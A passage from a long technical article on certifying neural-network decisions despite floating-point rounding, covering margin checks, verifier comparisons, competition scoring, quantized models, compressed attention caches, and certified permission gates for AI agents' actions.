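The theory also doesn't cover the many programs that merge several operations into one to save time, or the GPU kernels and accelerators that use their own rounding rules. The simplest merged operation, which multiplies and adds with a single rounding, is an exception, because Kellison and colleagues proved the same bound for sums that use it. Jeannerod and Rump exclude Strassen's method for multiplying matrices because it saves multiplications by first combining the numbers. The Winograd convolutions that Jia and Rinard attacked work in a similar way, so the bound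 can't be taken to cover them.

The theory also assumes that activation functions don't round, which is true of the ReLU but not of functions that involve an exponential. El arar and colleagues include a separate error for the activation in each layer, but they analyse a single run on one input, not all inputs within a radius. Murray expects their approach to carry over and add one more term to the recurrence. The same should go for residual connections, which add a layer's input to its output. The theory probably covers convolutions already, because a convolution is a matrix multiplication with many zero weights, but the certifier handles only dense ReLU networks.

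A machine-checked error bound can apply to the code that runs. *Trustworthy Numerical Software in the Age of AI* (2026), a survey of such proofs, cites the library of Kellison and colleagues as an example. They wrote a C program that multiplies a sparse matrix by a vector, and proved that it performs exactly the operations in their model and that its rounding error stays within the bound. A dense network is mainly a series of matrix-vector multiplications, but a proof for one C program would not cover a GPU library.

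## 2026: how many decisions the rounding-aware check still certifies

Murray ran the new check on six single-precision networks, each with its full standard test set, to measure how many decisions it can certify, which the soundness theorem doesn't show. Three are the MNIST, Fashion MNIST and CIFAR-10 networks of Tobler and colleagues. Two others classify handwritten characters from EMNIST, one into 62 classes and the other into 47. The sixth is for HIGGS, a physics benchmark with 28 measurements per case and two possible classes.

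| Test set | Radius | Test inputs | Original check | Rounding-aware check | With measurements |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST | 0.3 | 10,000 | 95.74% | 95.50% | 95.65% |
| Fashion MNIST | 0.25 | 10,000 | 83.65% | 82.16% | 82.98% |
| EMNIST, 62 classes | 0.3 | 116,323 | 86.17% | 85.01% | 85.66% |
| EMNIST, 47 classes | 0.3 | 18,800 | 77.75% | 74.06% | 76.24% |
| HIGGS | 0.1 | 500,000 | 82.88% | 76.76% | 81.62% |
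| CIFAR-10 | 0.141 | 10,000 | 46.12% | 18.90% | 32.95% |

Each percentage is the share of test inputs certified. The original check ignores rounding in the network, and the last column uses extra measurements explained below.

On MNIST, allowing for rounding removes 24 of 9,574 certificates. Murray calls the loss small on every network except the one for CIFAR-10. That understates the loss on HIGGS, where the wrapper sends about 30,600 more cases to the fallback, an increase of more than a third. On CIFAR-10, the wrapper loses 59% of its certificates, and the share of images it refuses rises from 54% to 81%.

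Most of the lost certificates were probably true, because the earlier search at these radii refuted none on the MNIST, Fashion MNIST and CIFAR-10 networks. The certificates were therefore lost mainly because the bound overestimates the rounding error.

The new check rejects every known false certificate. At the standard radii, it also certifies nothing on the networks altered with large biases. Someone who supplies such a network can therefore no longer exploit false certificates, but can still make the wrapper refuse every decision.

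The number format has the largest effect on how many decisions the rounding-aware check certifies. The check certifies nothing on any of the networks in half precision, but in double precision it certifies exactly the same decisions as the original check. Where a system can run its network in double precision, doing so is the simplest way to avoid losing certified decisions.

### Why CIFAR-10 loses the most

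The threshold L × epsilon grows with the radius. The rounding allowance grows with the length of the input (the square root of its summed squared values), because each rounding error is proportional to the number being rounded. A long input and a small radius are therefore the worst combination. Murray compared three networks by dividing the average rounding allowance by the average L × epsilon:

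| Network | Input length ÷ radius | Rounding allowance ÷ (L × epsilon) |
|---|---|---|
| EMNIST, 62 classes | 35 | 0.08 |
| HIGGS, 512 neurons per layer | 52 | 0.17 |
| CIFAR-10 | 207 | 1.09 |

On CIFAR-10 a decision thus needs a margin roughly twice as large as before.

The EMNIST network with 62 classes is a useful control because its hidden layers are the same sizes as those of the CIFAR-10 network. It lost 1.16 percentage points, compared with 27.22 for CIFAR-10, so the number and width of the hidden layers can't explain the difference. The control is imperfect because the CIFAR-10 network has 3,072 inputs and the EMNIST network has 784. This makes the first layer's rounding factor about four times as large in the CIFAR-10 network, in addition to the effect of the longer input. But image size is part of the task, so the result still supports Murray's conclusion that the task matters more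 here than the scale of the network.

However, the rounding-aware check certifies fewer decisions on wider networks. Murray trained HIGGS networks with 128, 256, 512 and 1,024 neurons per layer and tested each on 10,000 cases. The original check certified about 82.5% of cases at every width, but accounting for rounding lowered that share by 0.42 percentage points at the narrowest width and 5.93 at the widest. The loss became 14 times as large as width increased eightfold, though Murray describes this growth as modest. Nobody has shown how the rounding-aware check would do on networks with a billion parameters, which the original check can already handle.

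CIFAR-10 was also the hardest case before accounting for rounding. Attacks changed the decision on 33.4% of the test images, and the original check certified 46.1%. The other 20.5% may be stable but have no certificate, which suggests that L is much too large for this network. Many of the certified decisions probably passed by a small margin.

### Measuring the network before deployment

The error bound assumes the worst-case error in every layer. Murray tightens it by also running the network in double precision and taking two kinds of measurement.

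One measurement limits the rounding error at the original input x. The tester runs the network on x in both formats and compares the outputs of the last hidden layer. The double-precision run has a rounding error of its own, but the formulas for D from the theorem limit it to a tiny amount. Therefore

error of the single-precision run ≤ (distance between the two outputs) + (error limit of the double-precision run)

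In the running example, the worst-case limit was about 0.0061. If the single- and double-precision outputs were 0.0001 apart, the new limit would be barely above 0.0001, because the limit for double precision is about 10^-11. The comparison is sound because double precision can represent every single-precision weight exactly, so both runs use the same network.

Nobody can measure every other input within the radius, so the allowance for those inputs still has to come from a calculation. The new rounding error in each layer is proportional to r, the limit on the length of the numbers entering it. The basic check calculates r by multiplying the spectral norms of the earlier layers, which usually gives far too large a number. The tighter limit starts from the length measured at x:

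new r = (measured length) + epsilon × (product of the spectral norms so far) + (error limit of the double-precision run)

In the example, the input has length 10, the radius is 0.3 and the first layer magnifies lengths by at most a factor of 2, so the calculated r after that layer is 2 × (10 + 0.3) = 20.6. If the length after that layer is 6 in the double-precision run, the new limit is 6 + 2 × 0.3 = 6.6, and the allowance for new rounding errors in the second layer shrinks by about two thirds.

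On CIFAR-10, the first measurement alone raises the certified share from 18.90% to 30.14%, and both together raise it to 32.95%, recovering about half of the loss from rounding. On HIGGS, the measurements recover about four fifths of the loss.

These certificates also apply to machines other than the one that took the measurements. The measurements establish facts about the exact network's margin at x and the lengths inside it, and the rounding allowance for the deployed runs still covers every order of addition.

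However, each measurement helps certify only the input it was taken on. A wrapper that used this method on live decisions would need a double-precision run for every new input, and could then use the double-precision answer instead. The method is more useful for reporting, before deployment, how robust a single-precision network is on a test set.

### Computing the constants in seconds

Running Gram iteration in double precision cut the time to compute the CIFAR-10 constants from many hours to 19.5 seconds. The program must allow for rounding errors at every step, but the square roots at the end shrink these allowances.

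A square root halves a small relative error, so an overestimate of two parts in a million becomes one part in a million. Errors from the later steps go through the most square roots and nearly vanish, so the result can stay above the true norm without being noticeably too large.

The computation took from 5.5 seconds for MNIST to 192 seconds for the HIGGS network with 1,024 neurons per layer. Doubling the width roughly quadruples the time. After that, each decision took 2 to 8 milliseconds, or 5 to 16 with both measurements. The number of classes has little effect, and the network with 62 classes took less time per decision than the HIGGS network with two.

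Murray used the AI tools Claude Code and ChatGPT to write the Python program behind these results, which still has no proof of correctness.

### Comparison with ERAN's GPUPoly

ERAN, a set of verification tools from ETH Zürich, is to Murray's knowledge the only other publicly available verifier that accounts for rounding in the network and has handled networks of this size. Its GPUPoly component bounds each neuron above and below with linear expressions in the neurons of the previous layer. It then substitutes these expressions backwards, layer by layer, until the bounds depend only on the input.

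GPUPoly's mode for single-precision networks also does its own calculations in single precision. Its verified robust accuracy was 90.46% on MNIST and at most 0.02% on the other four image networks. Murray thought that comparing against this mode would mostly measure the rounding in GPUPoly's own arithmetic, and so built a version more favourable to GPUPoly. This version calculates in double precision and allows for single-precision rounding only in the products. It leaves out the rounding of the input and most of the rounding in the additions, so it is not a sound verifier for single precision, and a sound version would certify no more than it does.

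The two tools also certify different sets of changes, and GPUPoly's set is easier to certify. The margin check limits the total length of the change, whereas GPUPoly limits the change to each pixel. Murray set GPUPoly's limit to the radius divided by the square root of the number of input values. For MNIST, this is 0.3 / 28, or about 0.011. Every change within GPUPoly's limit is then also within the margin check's radius, but the margin check covers many others, such as a larger change to a single pixel.

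These are the verified robust accuracies:

| Test set | Margin check, exact arithmetic | Margin check, single precision | Same, with measurements | GPUPoly, exact arithmetic | GPUPoly, single precision (generous) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST | 95.40% | 95.17% | 95.31% | 97.09% | 96.73% |
| Fashion MNIST | 79.54% | 78.47% | 79.08% | 49.43% | 17.49% |
| CIFAR-10 | 35.95% | 16.96% | 27.52% | 41.26% | 3.00% |
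| EMNIST, 62 classes | 75.37% | 74.54% | 75.01% | 74.46% | 52.13% |
| EMNIST, 47 classes | 71.25% | 68.33% | 70.06% | 54.54% | 0.69% |

After accounting for rounding, the margin check with measurements still certifies at least 98% as many decisions as it does under exact arithmetic on four networks, and 77% as many on CIFAR-10. Without measurements, the CIFAR-10 figure is 47%. GPUPoly keeps 99.6% of its exact-arithmetic count on MNIST, 70% on the larger EMNIST set, and between 1% and 35% on the other three. On CIFAR-10, GPUPoly certifies more decisions than the margin check under exact arithmetic, but far fewer after accounting for rounding.

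However, the choice of networks favours the margin check. All five were trained to have a small Lipschitz constant, which the margin check needs and GPUPoly does not. The comparison doesn't show which tool would do better on networks trained for GPUPoly's kind of bound, or with larger limits per pixel.

GPUPoly took between 92 and 547 milliseconds per image on an NVIDIA A10 graphics card, while the margin check ran on a laptop's processor. The slowest mode of the margin check was still 11 to 26 times faster, including its one-off computation spread over the test set.

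### Why a charge on every product costs more

Murray attributes GPUPoly's larger losses to where it allows for rounding. GPUPoly widens every product slightly in both directions, then uses the widened numbers in the next layer's products, which it widens again. Because the direction of each rounding error is unknown, the widths add up even where positive and negative weights would make the errors cancel.

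The margin check instead subtracts a single allowance from the final margin. When an existing error passes through a layer, the bound on that error scales mainly with the layer's spectral norm, which accounts for cancellation.

Suppose a layer turns (a, b) into (0.6a + 0.8b, −0.8a + 0.6b). This rotates the pair without changing its length, so an error of length 1 still has length 1 after ten such layers. If we keep only a separate width for each number, the signs are lost and the widths grow by a factor of 1.4 per layer, or about 29 over ten layers. With 128 neurons, the factor per layer can reach the square root of 128, about 11. GPUPoly tracks signs in its main expressions but can't for the rounding allowances.

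### Other verifiers that allow for rounding

PyRAT, the verifier that uses rounded interval arithmetic, comes from the French research centre CEA. *Neural Network Verification with PyRAT* (Lemesle, Lehmann and Le Gall, 2024) describes it as sound with respect to real arithmetic, so its certificates account for rounding in PyRAT's own calculations but not in the network's. Users can turn the sound mode off to save time.

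FMIPVerify does allow for rounding in the network. It translates the question into an optimization problem in which some variables must be whole numbers. According to Murray, its developers tested it on MNIST and Fashion MNIST images shrunk to 7 × 7 pixels, with networks about a tenth the size of those in Murray's main test. The networks in Murray's main test have between about 216,000 and 4.2 million weights.

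Tsao and Talbot note that some verifiers round their bounds outward but pass the cases they can't settle to a general optimization solver. If that solver doesn't control its rounding, the final verdict may be unsound.

### How the verification competitions treat rounding

The annual competition VNN-COMP awards 10 points for a correct verdict and deducts 150 for an incorrect one. A tool has to supply a counterexample when it reports a violation, but it doesn't have to supply any evidence when it reports that a property holds. The judges accept that verdict unless another tool finds a valid counterexample, so a false certificate that nobody refutes earns as many points as a true one.

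In 2025 the judges scored the results twice, once with no tolerance for rounding differences between machines and once with a tolerance of 10^-6. *The 6th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2025)* gives both sets of incorrect results for the main track:

| Tool | No tolerance | Tolerance of 10^-6 |
|---|---|---|
| SobolBox | 55 | 437 |
| CORA | 2 | 20 |
| NNV | 0 | 19 |
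| NeuralSAT | 5 | 17 |
| PyRAT | 0 | 2 |

The total rose from 62 to 495, and two tools swapped places in the ranking. SobolBox accounts for most of the total. Its developer acknowledges that the tool is unsound when it reports that a property holds, because it estimates the range of outputs from samples. The increase doesn't prove that the other tools made more mistakes, since a counterexample that is valid only with the tolerance may not violate the original property.

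The 2026 rules are stricter. The judges ran every counterexample on a CPU with the same version of ONNX Runtime, and the input had to meet the stated conditions exactly. If the output missed a violation by no more than 10^-4, the tool still received full points, but the judges did not count that counterexample against tools that had reported that the property holds. Two contradictory answers can therefore still both earn points, but a near miss no longer makes a correct proof count as wrong.

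*The 7th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2026)* lists 955 incorrect results for a new tool, Agate, whose developer blames a late bug that produced invalid counterexamples. NeuralSAT had 94, nnenum had 58, and the winner, alpha-beta-CROWN, had one. These counts also include missing counterexamples, so they don't show how many false certificates the tools issued. Vibecheck, which came second, had no incorrect results, although its developers had an AI write most of the code.

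PyRAT came third in 2026, also without a known error. But its team chose a machine with a graphics card, and PyRAT's protection against rounding errors doesn't cover calculations done on the card.

Two of the competition's test collections can reveal a false certificate even when no competing tool finds a counterexample. One consists of 100 problems whose answers the designer knew in advance, and the other includes problems with hidden counterexamples that standard attacks rarely find. Both can expose mistakes of any kind, not only rounding errors. In the longer term, the organizers aim to require a proof whenever a tool reports that a property holds.

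## 2025 and 2026: wrappers for models run at reduced precision

Murray's margin check certifies nothing in half precision, but many deployed models use 16 bits or fewer per number to save memory, time and power. Converting a network to such a format, called quantization, usually changes a few of its decisions. A wrapper on a quantized network can therefore certify that the network's answer is the one the original would have given, which is a different property from robustness. Such a certificate does not guarantee anything about nearby inputs, and if the original's answer is wrong, the certified answer is wrong too.

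A typical quantization scheme divides each number by a step size, rounds the result to a whole number and limits it to the available range. With a step of 0.1 and whole numbers from 0 to 255, the value 3.74 becomes 37, which stands for 3.7. The value 30 becomes 255, which stands for 25.5. The error is at most half a step for values inside the range but has no limit for values outside it.

### Certifying agreement with the original network

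Running both networks on every input would reveal every disagreement, but then quantization would save nothing. Kabaha and Drachsler Cohen (2025), in *Quantization with Guaranteed Floating-Point Neural Network Classifications*, instead calculate in advance how large the quantized network's margin can be when it disagrees with the original. For each answer c, their tool CoMPAQt computes

d_c = the largest margin by which the quantized network can choose c on any input where the original chooses something else

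At run time, the wrapper accepts c if the margin is greater than d_c. Otherwise the two networks might disagree, and the wrapper tries a more precise version.

Suppose d_c is 10 for the 8-bit network, 5 for a 12-bit version and 1 for a 16-bit version. If the 8-bit network chooses c with a margin of 2, the wrapper skips the 12-bit version, whose margin would probably also be too small, and runs the 16-bit one. If the 16-bit version's margin is above 1, the wrapper accepts its answer; otherwise it runs the original network. Every input gets the answer the original network would give, so the wrapper never has to refuse.

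Computing d_c is hard because it covers every possible input rather than a small region around one. CoMPAQt extends MIPVerify, the solver-based verifier that Jia and Rinard attacked. An 8-bit neuron's output is a staircase with up to 256 levels, and describing it exactly would take ten yes-or-no variables. CoMPAQt encloses the staircase in a sloping band, which takes only one or two variables. It also bounds the difference between each neuron's output and that of its counterpart in the original network. If the solver reaches its 1.5-hour limit, the value of d_c it returns may be too high, which causes extra work but no false certificates.

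These are the results for some of the networks:

| Network | Certified, 8 bits | Certified, 12 bits | Certified, 16 bits | Actual agreement, 8 bits |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Income prediction, dense | 64.1% | 96.3% | 99.7% | 98.7% |
| Credit card default, dense | 80.8% | 99.0% | 99.9% | 99.8% |
| MNIST, dense | 14.0% | 91.0% | 99.4% | 98.7% |
| MNIST, convolutional | 15.0% | 94.9% | 99.6% | 99.0% |

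On MNIST, the 8-bit networks almost always agree with the originals, but the wrapper can certify only about one answer in seven.

Kabaha and Drachsler Cohen estimate the computation a multiplication takes as the square of its number of bits, so an 8-bit multiplication takes one ninth as much as a single-precision one. On average, starting at 8 bits reduced the computation for multiplications to less than a quarter of the original network's. On MNIST, starting at 12 bits took less computation than starting at 8, because most 8-bit runs had to be followed by a second run. These savings are calculated from bit widths, not measured in time or energy. The device also has to store every version of the network.

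The networks are small. The dense ones have two hidden layers of 50 neurons, or about 42,000 weights for MNIST, roughly a fifth as many as the smallest network in Murray's main test.

For devices that can't hold the larger versions, CoMPAQt offers a group of low-precision networks trained separately for the same task. The wrapper returns the first answer it can certify, or an answer marked as uncertain if it can't certify any. This guarantee is weaker because each certificate ties a quantized network only to its own full-precision counterpart. Separately trained networks can disagree, so a certified answer from the second network may differ from the first one's answer. The version with increasing precision avoids this because it compares every network with the same original.

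A rare disagreement can matter when each decision affects the next input. Kabaha and Drachsler Cohen simulated 10,000 encounters between two aircraft, using small networks trained on the ACAS Xu collision-avoidance system. The aircraft's path differed from the original by an average of 72,104 feet with ordinary 8-bit networks, and by 4,669 feet even with 16-bit networks. With the wrapper, the paths were identical, and multiplication took about a sixth as much computation. A different path can still be safe. In one illustrated encounter, the 8-bit networks kept the aircraft a safe distance apart, while 4-bit networks brought them within 500 feet of each other.

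The proof assumes that the original network computes with exact real numbers, although the paper's title refers to floating-point classifications. The experiments ran in PyTorch and summed products in single precision. An accepted answer could therefore differ from the original's actual output when the original's top classes are nearly tied. Rounding in the solver could also make d_c slightly too low. One possible fix is to compute d_c over all inputs where the original's margin for c is below a rounding allowance like Murray's, instead of below zero. The quantized network and the solver would need allowances too.

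### Bounding the error from a compressed attention cache

Language models process text as tokens, which are words or pieces of words. In each attention layer, the model stores two lists of numbers for every token, a key and a value. To process the next token, it compares a new list, the query, with all the keys. A softmax turns the comparison scores into weights, and the output is the weighted average of the values. The stored keys and values form the KV cache. For a model with about 7 billion parameters and a text of 128,000 tokens, the cache is larger than the model, so operators often compress it.

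Wei, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *WitCert*, bound the share of the attention weight that compression can move from some tokens to others. Their gate works as follows:

1. When the program compresses a key, it records the size of the resulting error in each of 16 groups of numbers.
2. When a query arrives, the program multiplies these sizes by the sizes of the query's own groups. The scaled sum gives a limit c on the error in that token's score.
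3. It averages e^c over all tokens, weighted by the attention they receive from the compressed cache. If the average is A, compression has moved at most (A² − 1)/2 of the attention.
4. If this bound is above a threshold, usually 0.2, the program fetches exact keys and values from a copy in main memory and recalculates.

Suppose two tokens each receive half the attention and c is 0.1 for both. Then A is about 1.105 and the bound is 0.11. If one score is 0.1 too high and the other 0.1 too low, the true shift is 0.05. An earlier formula gave a bound of 0.006 for the same case, which is smaller than the true shift, so the certificate would have been false. That formula had passed 32,256 checks because they compared average shifts with average bounds over many queries.

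This bound works with any compression method that keeps an approximate key for every token, but it is useful only at around 8 bits. At 4 bits it is about 1,289 times too large. A tighter bound requires the paper's own 8-bit method, which adds random noise before rounding and subtracts it afterwards. With a failure probability of 1% per request, the tighter bound certified 54% to 81% of steps on three models with 6 to 7 billion parameters.

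The proof of the tighter bound, unlike that of the first, assumes that the queries don't depend on the random noise. This assumption is false when a model writes freely, because each new token depends on earlier results from the compressed cache. Wei and colleagues checked 1,000 freely generated answers and found no violations, but they describe this as validation, not proof.

In the serving program SGLang, the 8-bit cache held 1.88 times as many tokens in the same memory. Throughput fell by 18% to 25% in the standard test, and by 57% with many short requests at once.

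### Why a bound on one step doesn't certify the answer

The certificate in *WitCert* covers one attention calculation in one layer for one token. The rest of the model then processes the result of that calculation and can enlarge or cancel the error. *WitCert* does not include a margin check, which would multiply the effects of all the layers and compare the product with the final margin. If two candidates for the next token are nearly tied, even a small certified error could change the token, and with it the rest of the answer.

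Wei and colleagues tested how errors combine in a 28-layer model that had to retrieve a fact hidden in a longer text. They applied KIVI, an aggressive 2-bit compression method, to each layer separately and to all the layers together. Compressing any single layer caused no loss of accuracy, but compressing all of them lowered it from 100% to 95.8%, a failure that layer-by-layer testing would have missed.

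That drop is one wrong answer in 24, which is weak evidence by itself. On a harder set of 150 prompts, compressing all the layers lowered the score by 8.1 points (95% confidence interval 2.6 to 13.8), so the drop there is probably not due to chance.

A large shift in attention doesn't always make the answer wrong. KIVI moved more than a fifth of the attention in 21.9% of steps, yet the model still found the hidden fact 95.8% of the time. A bound that allows for the worst case at every step will therefore reject many harmless compressions. Wei and colleagues consider certifying several layers together an open problem.

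The improvements in answer quality are presented as test results. With a simple 8-bit floating-point cache, the model scored 22.8 on the 150 prompts, compared with 79.3 without compression. Adding the gate raised the 8-bit score to 79.7. But the gate used a threshold of 5, so it only ranked steps by risk. Any threshold of 1 or more certifies nothing, because the fraction of attention that moves can't exceed 1.

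The proof and the program again use different arithmetic. The proof checker Lean verified the core theorems for real numbers, while the GPU kernels use 8-bit integers and 16- and 32-bit floating point. Wei and colleagues compared the formula with a 50-digit calculation and with a program written from the theorem alone, and report agreement to 40 digits. In SGLang, the kernel's result was within about 5 parts in a million of a reference program's. These tests support the formula and the code, but they don't bound the kernel's rounding error for every input, so when the kernel reports a bound just below the threshold, the exact bound could be above it.

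A mismatch between number formats caused a more serious error during development. The program rounded keys with a step size in single precision but stored that step in half precision. When it read the keys back with the slightly different step, some keys were off by more than half a step, the most the proof allows. Wei and colleagues counted 1,639 violations before they made the program round with the stored step.

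The fallback also failed because the program had never written the exact values to main memory, so the gate replaced compressed data with zeros and the score fell to 2.0. An earlier test had passed because it checked only that the program didn't crash and that data moved. After a one-line fix, the score was 78.8, compared with 78.7 for the uncompressed model.

### Limiting how far an update can lower a probability

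An update to a deployed network raises a similar problem, because it may improve the average prediction but spoil some that users already rely on. Khalili Sadaghiani and Nunez-Yanez (2026), in *Reference-Tail Trust*, certify a limit on the damage. For every possible answer,

updated probability ≥ e^(−H) × original probability

In the main tests H is 1, so each answer keeps at least 37% of its original probability, but the decision can still change. An answer that had a probability of 100% in the original model could fall to 37%, leaving up to 63% for another. A stricter limit applies to each call, which classifies 4,096 items at once. The largest drop in any answer's log-probability for each item, averaged over those items, can be at most 0.05, which is a drop of about 5% in probability.

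The main test network has 32 layers and classifies research papers in a citation graph. The update may adjust the numbers inside the second half of the layers. For each adjustment, the wrapper bounds how much the rest of the original network could magnify it, and deducts the possible damage from the budget. A global bound allows magnification by 1.386 per layer, or about 134 times over 15 layers, so the wrapper calculates tighter local bounds around the values in the current run. If the total exceeds the budget, the wrapper recalculates with even tighter bounds. If the total is still over the budget, it returns the original network's predictions for the whole call.

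Of 2,048 test calls, 2,035 passed the first check, six passed the second and seven fell back. The prediction loss (the negative logarithm of the probability given to the correct answer) fell by 0.0065 on average. The same update without the certificate lowered it by 0.0039. Each call took 1.42 times as long as a run of the original network. A simpler method that corrects only the final probabilities, under the same limits, lowered the loss by 0.0056 and took 1.25 times as long as the original, so most of the benefit doesn't require changes inside the network.

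Khalili Sadaghiani and Nunez-Yanez state that their proof, which assumes real-number arithmetic, applies to a running network only if the wrapper bounds all the rounding errors. Their checker rounds its own calculations in the safe direction. It also bounds the rounding error of the updated run and the single-precision error of the original network, and counts both against the budget. These steps cover rounding in the certifier and in the network, which neither CoMPAQt nor *WitCert* does. The proof still assumes that these bounds are valid and that the checker's code is correct.

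### Controllers that stay safe despite rounding

In a control system, rounding errors can add up over time even if each is harmless. *Of Good Demons and Bad Angels* (Teuber, Lohar and Beckert, 2025) illustrates this with a robot that moves towards a wall and can change its speed once per cycle. If the robot can't reverse, it is safe in exact arithmetic to choose any speed that won't carry it past the wall before the next cycle. But next to the wall the only safe speed is zero, and a rounding error that turns zero into a tiny forward speed causes a collision. Braking earlier doesn't help, because the same error could push the robot forward in every cycle until it hits the wall.

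The robot has to be able to reverse. If a cycle lasts T, the distance is p and the error in the speed is at most δ, the controller must choose a speed v such that

p − T × (v + δ) ≥ 0

With a cycle of one second, an error of up to 0.01 metres per second and a distance of 0.005 metres, v can be at most −0.005, so the robot has to back away.

Teuber and colleagues model control under error as a game in which one player, Demon, chooses the control actions and the other, Angel, chooses the errors. A control rule is robust if Demon can keep the system safe whatever Angel does. They then use a verifier for real arithmetic to prove that the neural network's choices stay safe under every error up to a chosen limit. The tool Daisy gives each variable in a fixed-point program enough bits to keep the program's rounding error within that limit.

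Murray calculates the error of a given number format, whereas here the safety proof sets the permitted error and the program has to stay within it. The proof requires no fallback at run time and holds for as long as the system operates, provided the model of the system's physical behaviour is correct.

Teuber and colleagues applied the method to two versions of adaptive cruise control for cars and to a system that prevents aircraft collisions by changing altitude. One of the published cruise-control rules had been proved safe in exact arithmetic but did not tolerate errors in its output, so they had to change it. They generated fixed-point programs for all three cases and used a hardware design tool to measure their running time in machine cycles. The proof covers the rounding in these programs, although the safety argument uses real numbers. The proof would not cover the same networks in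 floating point without a separate bound on their error.

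## 2026: certified gates on the actions of AI agents

An AI agent is a language model that uses software tools. It requests data from a tool, reads the result and chooses its next action. Many agents run behind a permission gate, a program that can block an action before it happens. *CAGE* (Delattre, Wang and Cao, 2026) presents a certified decision wrapper that serves as a permission gate. The wrapper takes a record returned by a tool and decides whether the agent may act on it.

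Suppose a bank's AI agent proposes to approve a payment. The record lists a risk score of 0.46, with a credit check as its source. The bank's policy permits approval for scores up to 0.60 from a credit check, but only up to 0.52 from a sanctions screen. An ordinary gate compares 0.46 with 0.60 and approves the payment. But the software that assembled the record may have attached an outdated source label, and the score may have changed slightly since the tool calculated it.

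CAGE approves an action only if the policy permits it for every record that the observed one might stand for:

approve action a on record z only if a is permitted on every z′ in B(z)

B(z) is the set of records that differ from z by at most one category error and whose numbers are within a distance epsilon of those in z. The operator lists in advance which category errors can occur. Delattre and colleagues rescale the numbers, most of them to the range 0 to 1, and set epsilon to 0.10.

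### Why separate certificates don't combine

It seems natural to certify the two kinds of error separately, first letting the score drift with the source fixed, then changing the source with the score fixed. In the example, both checks pass:

| Possible error | Highest possible score | Strictest threshold | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Score only | 0.56 | 0.60 | Pass |
| Source only | 0.46 | 0.52 | Pass |
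| Both | 0.56 | 0.52 | Fail |

The observed score is 0.14 below its threshold. Drift can use up 0.10 of that margin and a wrong source 0.08. Either alone fits within the margin, but together they total 0.18, so CAGE refuses the action and sends the case to a person.

Every score above 0.42 and up to 0.50 has this problem. The length of this range, here 0.08, is the smaller of the permitted drift and the gap between the two thresholds. In most of the tests, about 3% to 12% of records passed both separate checks but failed the joint one. In a simulated finance system that received only such records, a gate that combined two separate certificates allowed an unsafe payment every time, while the joint check allowed none.

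Delattre and colleagues wrote most of the test policies themselves, but they also found the same structure in a French social housing rule whose income ceiling depends on the zone. A gate that checked only the observed record granted all 1,773 applications that passed the separate checks but failed the joint one. However, the zone describes the applicant and is not a label that software attaches to a record. They also searched published agent tools for thresholds that depend on a record's source, but none of their 31 candidates had one. How often the problem occurs in deployed agents is unknown.

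### Three ways to certify the action

CAGE checks the whole range of numbers for every permitted combination of categories. If any combination fails, it refuses. Its three versions differ in how they check the numbers.

CAGE-Exact works directly from a written policy, which must be a list of linear limits for each combination of categories. Each limit has the form w · x ≤ b, where x is the list of numbers in the record. If x moves by a distance of up to epsilon, the largest possible increase in w · x is epsilon × (length of w). The gate adds this increase to w · x and compares the total with b, so it neither misses a violation nor refuses a safe action.

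CAGE-Lip is for cases where the policy exists only as labelled examples. It trains a network with a Lipschitz constant of 1 to score how clearly an action is permitted, then applies the margin check. The lowest score over all category combinations must exceed epsilon.

CAGE-RS uses randomized smoothing, so it can work with any network. It adds noise with a standard deviation of 0.10 to the numbers in the observed record and counts how often the network permits the action. The permitted share must be at least 90% throughout the neighbourhood, which requires a lower bound on that share of at least 98.87% at the observed record.

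That requirement is hard to meet with few noisy copies. If eight category combinations share a failure probability of 0.1%, a unanimous vote of 800 copies gives a lower bound of 98.88%, which is barely enough. This would explain why CAGE-RS approved only about 1.6% of the safe actions in a test with 800 copies.

The next table compares the three versions on simulated business records. The correct answers come from Open Policy Agent, a widely used policy engine. A false allow is an approval of an action that the policy forbids for at least one record in the neighbourhood. A safe action is one that the policy permits for every record in the neighbourhood.

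| Method | Certificate covers | False allows | Safe actions approved | Time per decision |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CAGE-Exact | Policy | 0 | 100% | under 0.001 ms |
| CAGE-Lip | Learned gate | 0 | 32–37% | 7–17 ms |
| CAGE-RS, 10,000 copies | Smoothed gate | 0 | 32–34% | 61–132 ms |
| Solver that checks the learned gate completely | Learned gate | 0–0.85% | 100% | about 1,700 ms |

The solver is too slow for most live decisions, but its results help explain why CAGE-Lip refused about two thirds of the safe actions. The solver certified the learned gate's answer on every safe action, so the network was right about all of them. The refused actions had scores too close to zero to pass CAGE-Lip's margin check.

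On ordinary traffic, where many actions are not safe in this sense, CAGE-Exact approved 57% of card payments and 46% of decisions about server monitoring data. No sound gate with the same neighbourhood could approve more, because CAGE-Exact already approves every safe action. In other settings, the learned versions approved only 2% to 14% of decisions and left the rest to human reviewers.

Some of the results with no false allows come from small samples. In one test based on European payment rules, CAGE approved only eight actions. None was a false allow, but the 95% confidence interval for the true rate extends up to 32%.

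### A certificate for the gate is not a certificate for the policy

CAGE-Exact certifies that the policy permits the action, while CAGE-Lip and CAGE-RS certify only that a learned gate would keep approving it. If the gate has learned the policy incorrectly, a valid certificate can cover a forbidden action. On card payments with a written policy, 8.2% of CAGE-Lip's approvals were false allows, although the margin check was correct for the gate.

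Delattre and colleagues measure gate fidelity by checking the gate's certified approvals against the policy across the whole neighbourhood. This check requires a written policy, which a learned gate is supposed to replace. Without a written policy, they can only compare the gate's decisions with known outcomes, such as which payments later proved fraudulent.

They tried this with a gate that was poor at recognizing fraud. Given one fraudulent and one legitimate payment, it ranked the fraudulent one as riskier only about 72% of the time. When fraudulent payments were changed within the neighbourhood to get them approved, CAGE-Lip let through 41% of them and CAGE-RS 4.4%. An uncertified gate let through about 48%, so CAGE-Lip's certificates gave little protection here. CAGE-Lip certified 72% of the legitimate payments, compared with 40% for CAGE-RS.

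Fidelity also fell when records had many numerical fields. CAGE-RS had no measured false allows with up to 50 fields, but with 100 fields, 23% of its approvals were false allows. The gate was still 92.1% accurate on the observed records in that case. High accuracy on those records is therefore weak evidence that the gate follows the policy throughout a neighbourhood.

One remedy is to give the gate only the fields that the policy uses. In a test where only 5 of 100 fields mattered, agreement with the policy rose from 74.2% to 98.3%.

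A network with a Lipschitz constant of 1 may be too flat to learn a sharp threshold, so Delattre and colleagues multiply the numerical inputs by a factor and raise the required margin to match. In one run with a factor of 2, a tenth of the approvals were false allows. They chose a factor of 6 using half of the data, and it gave no false allows on the other half.

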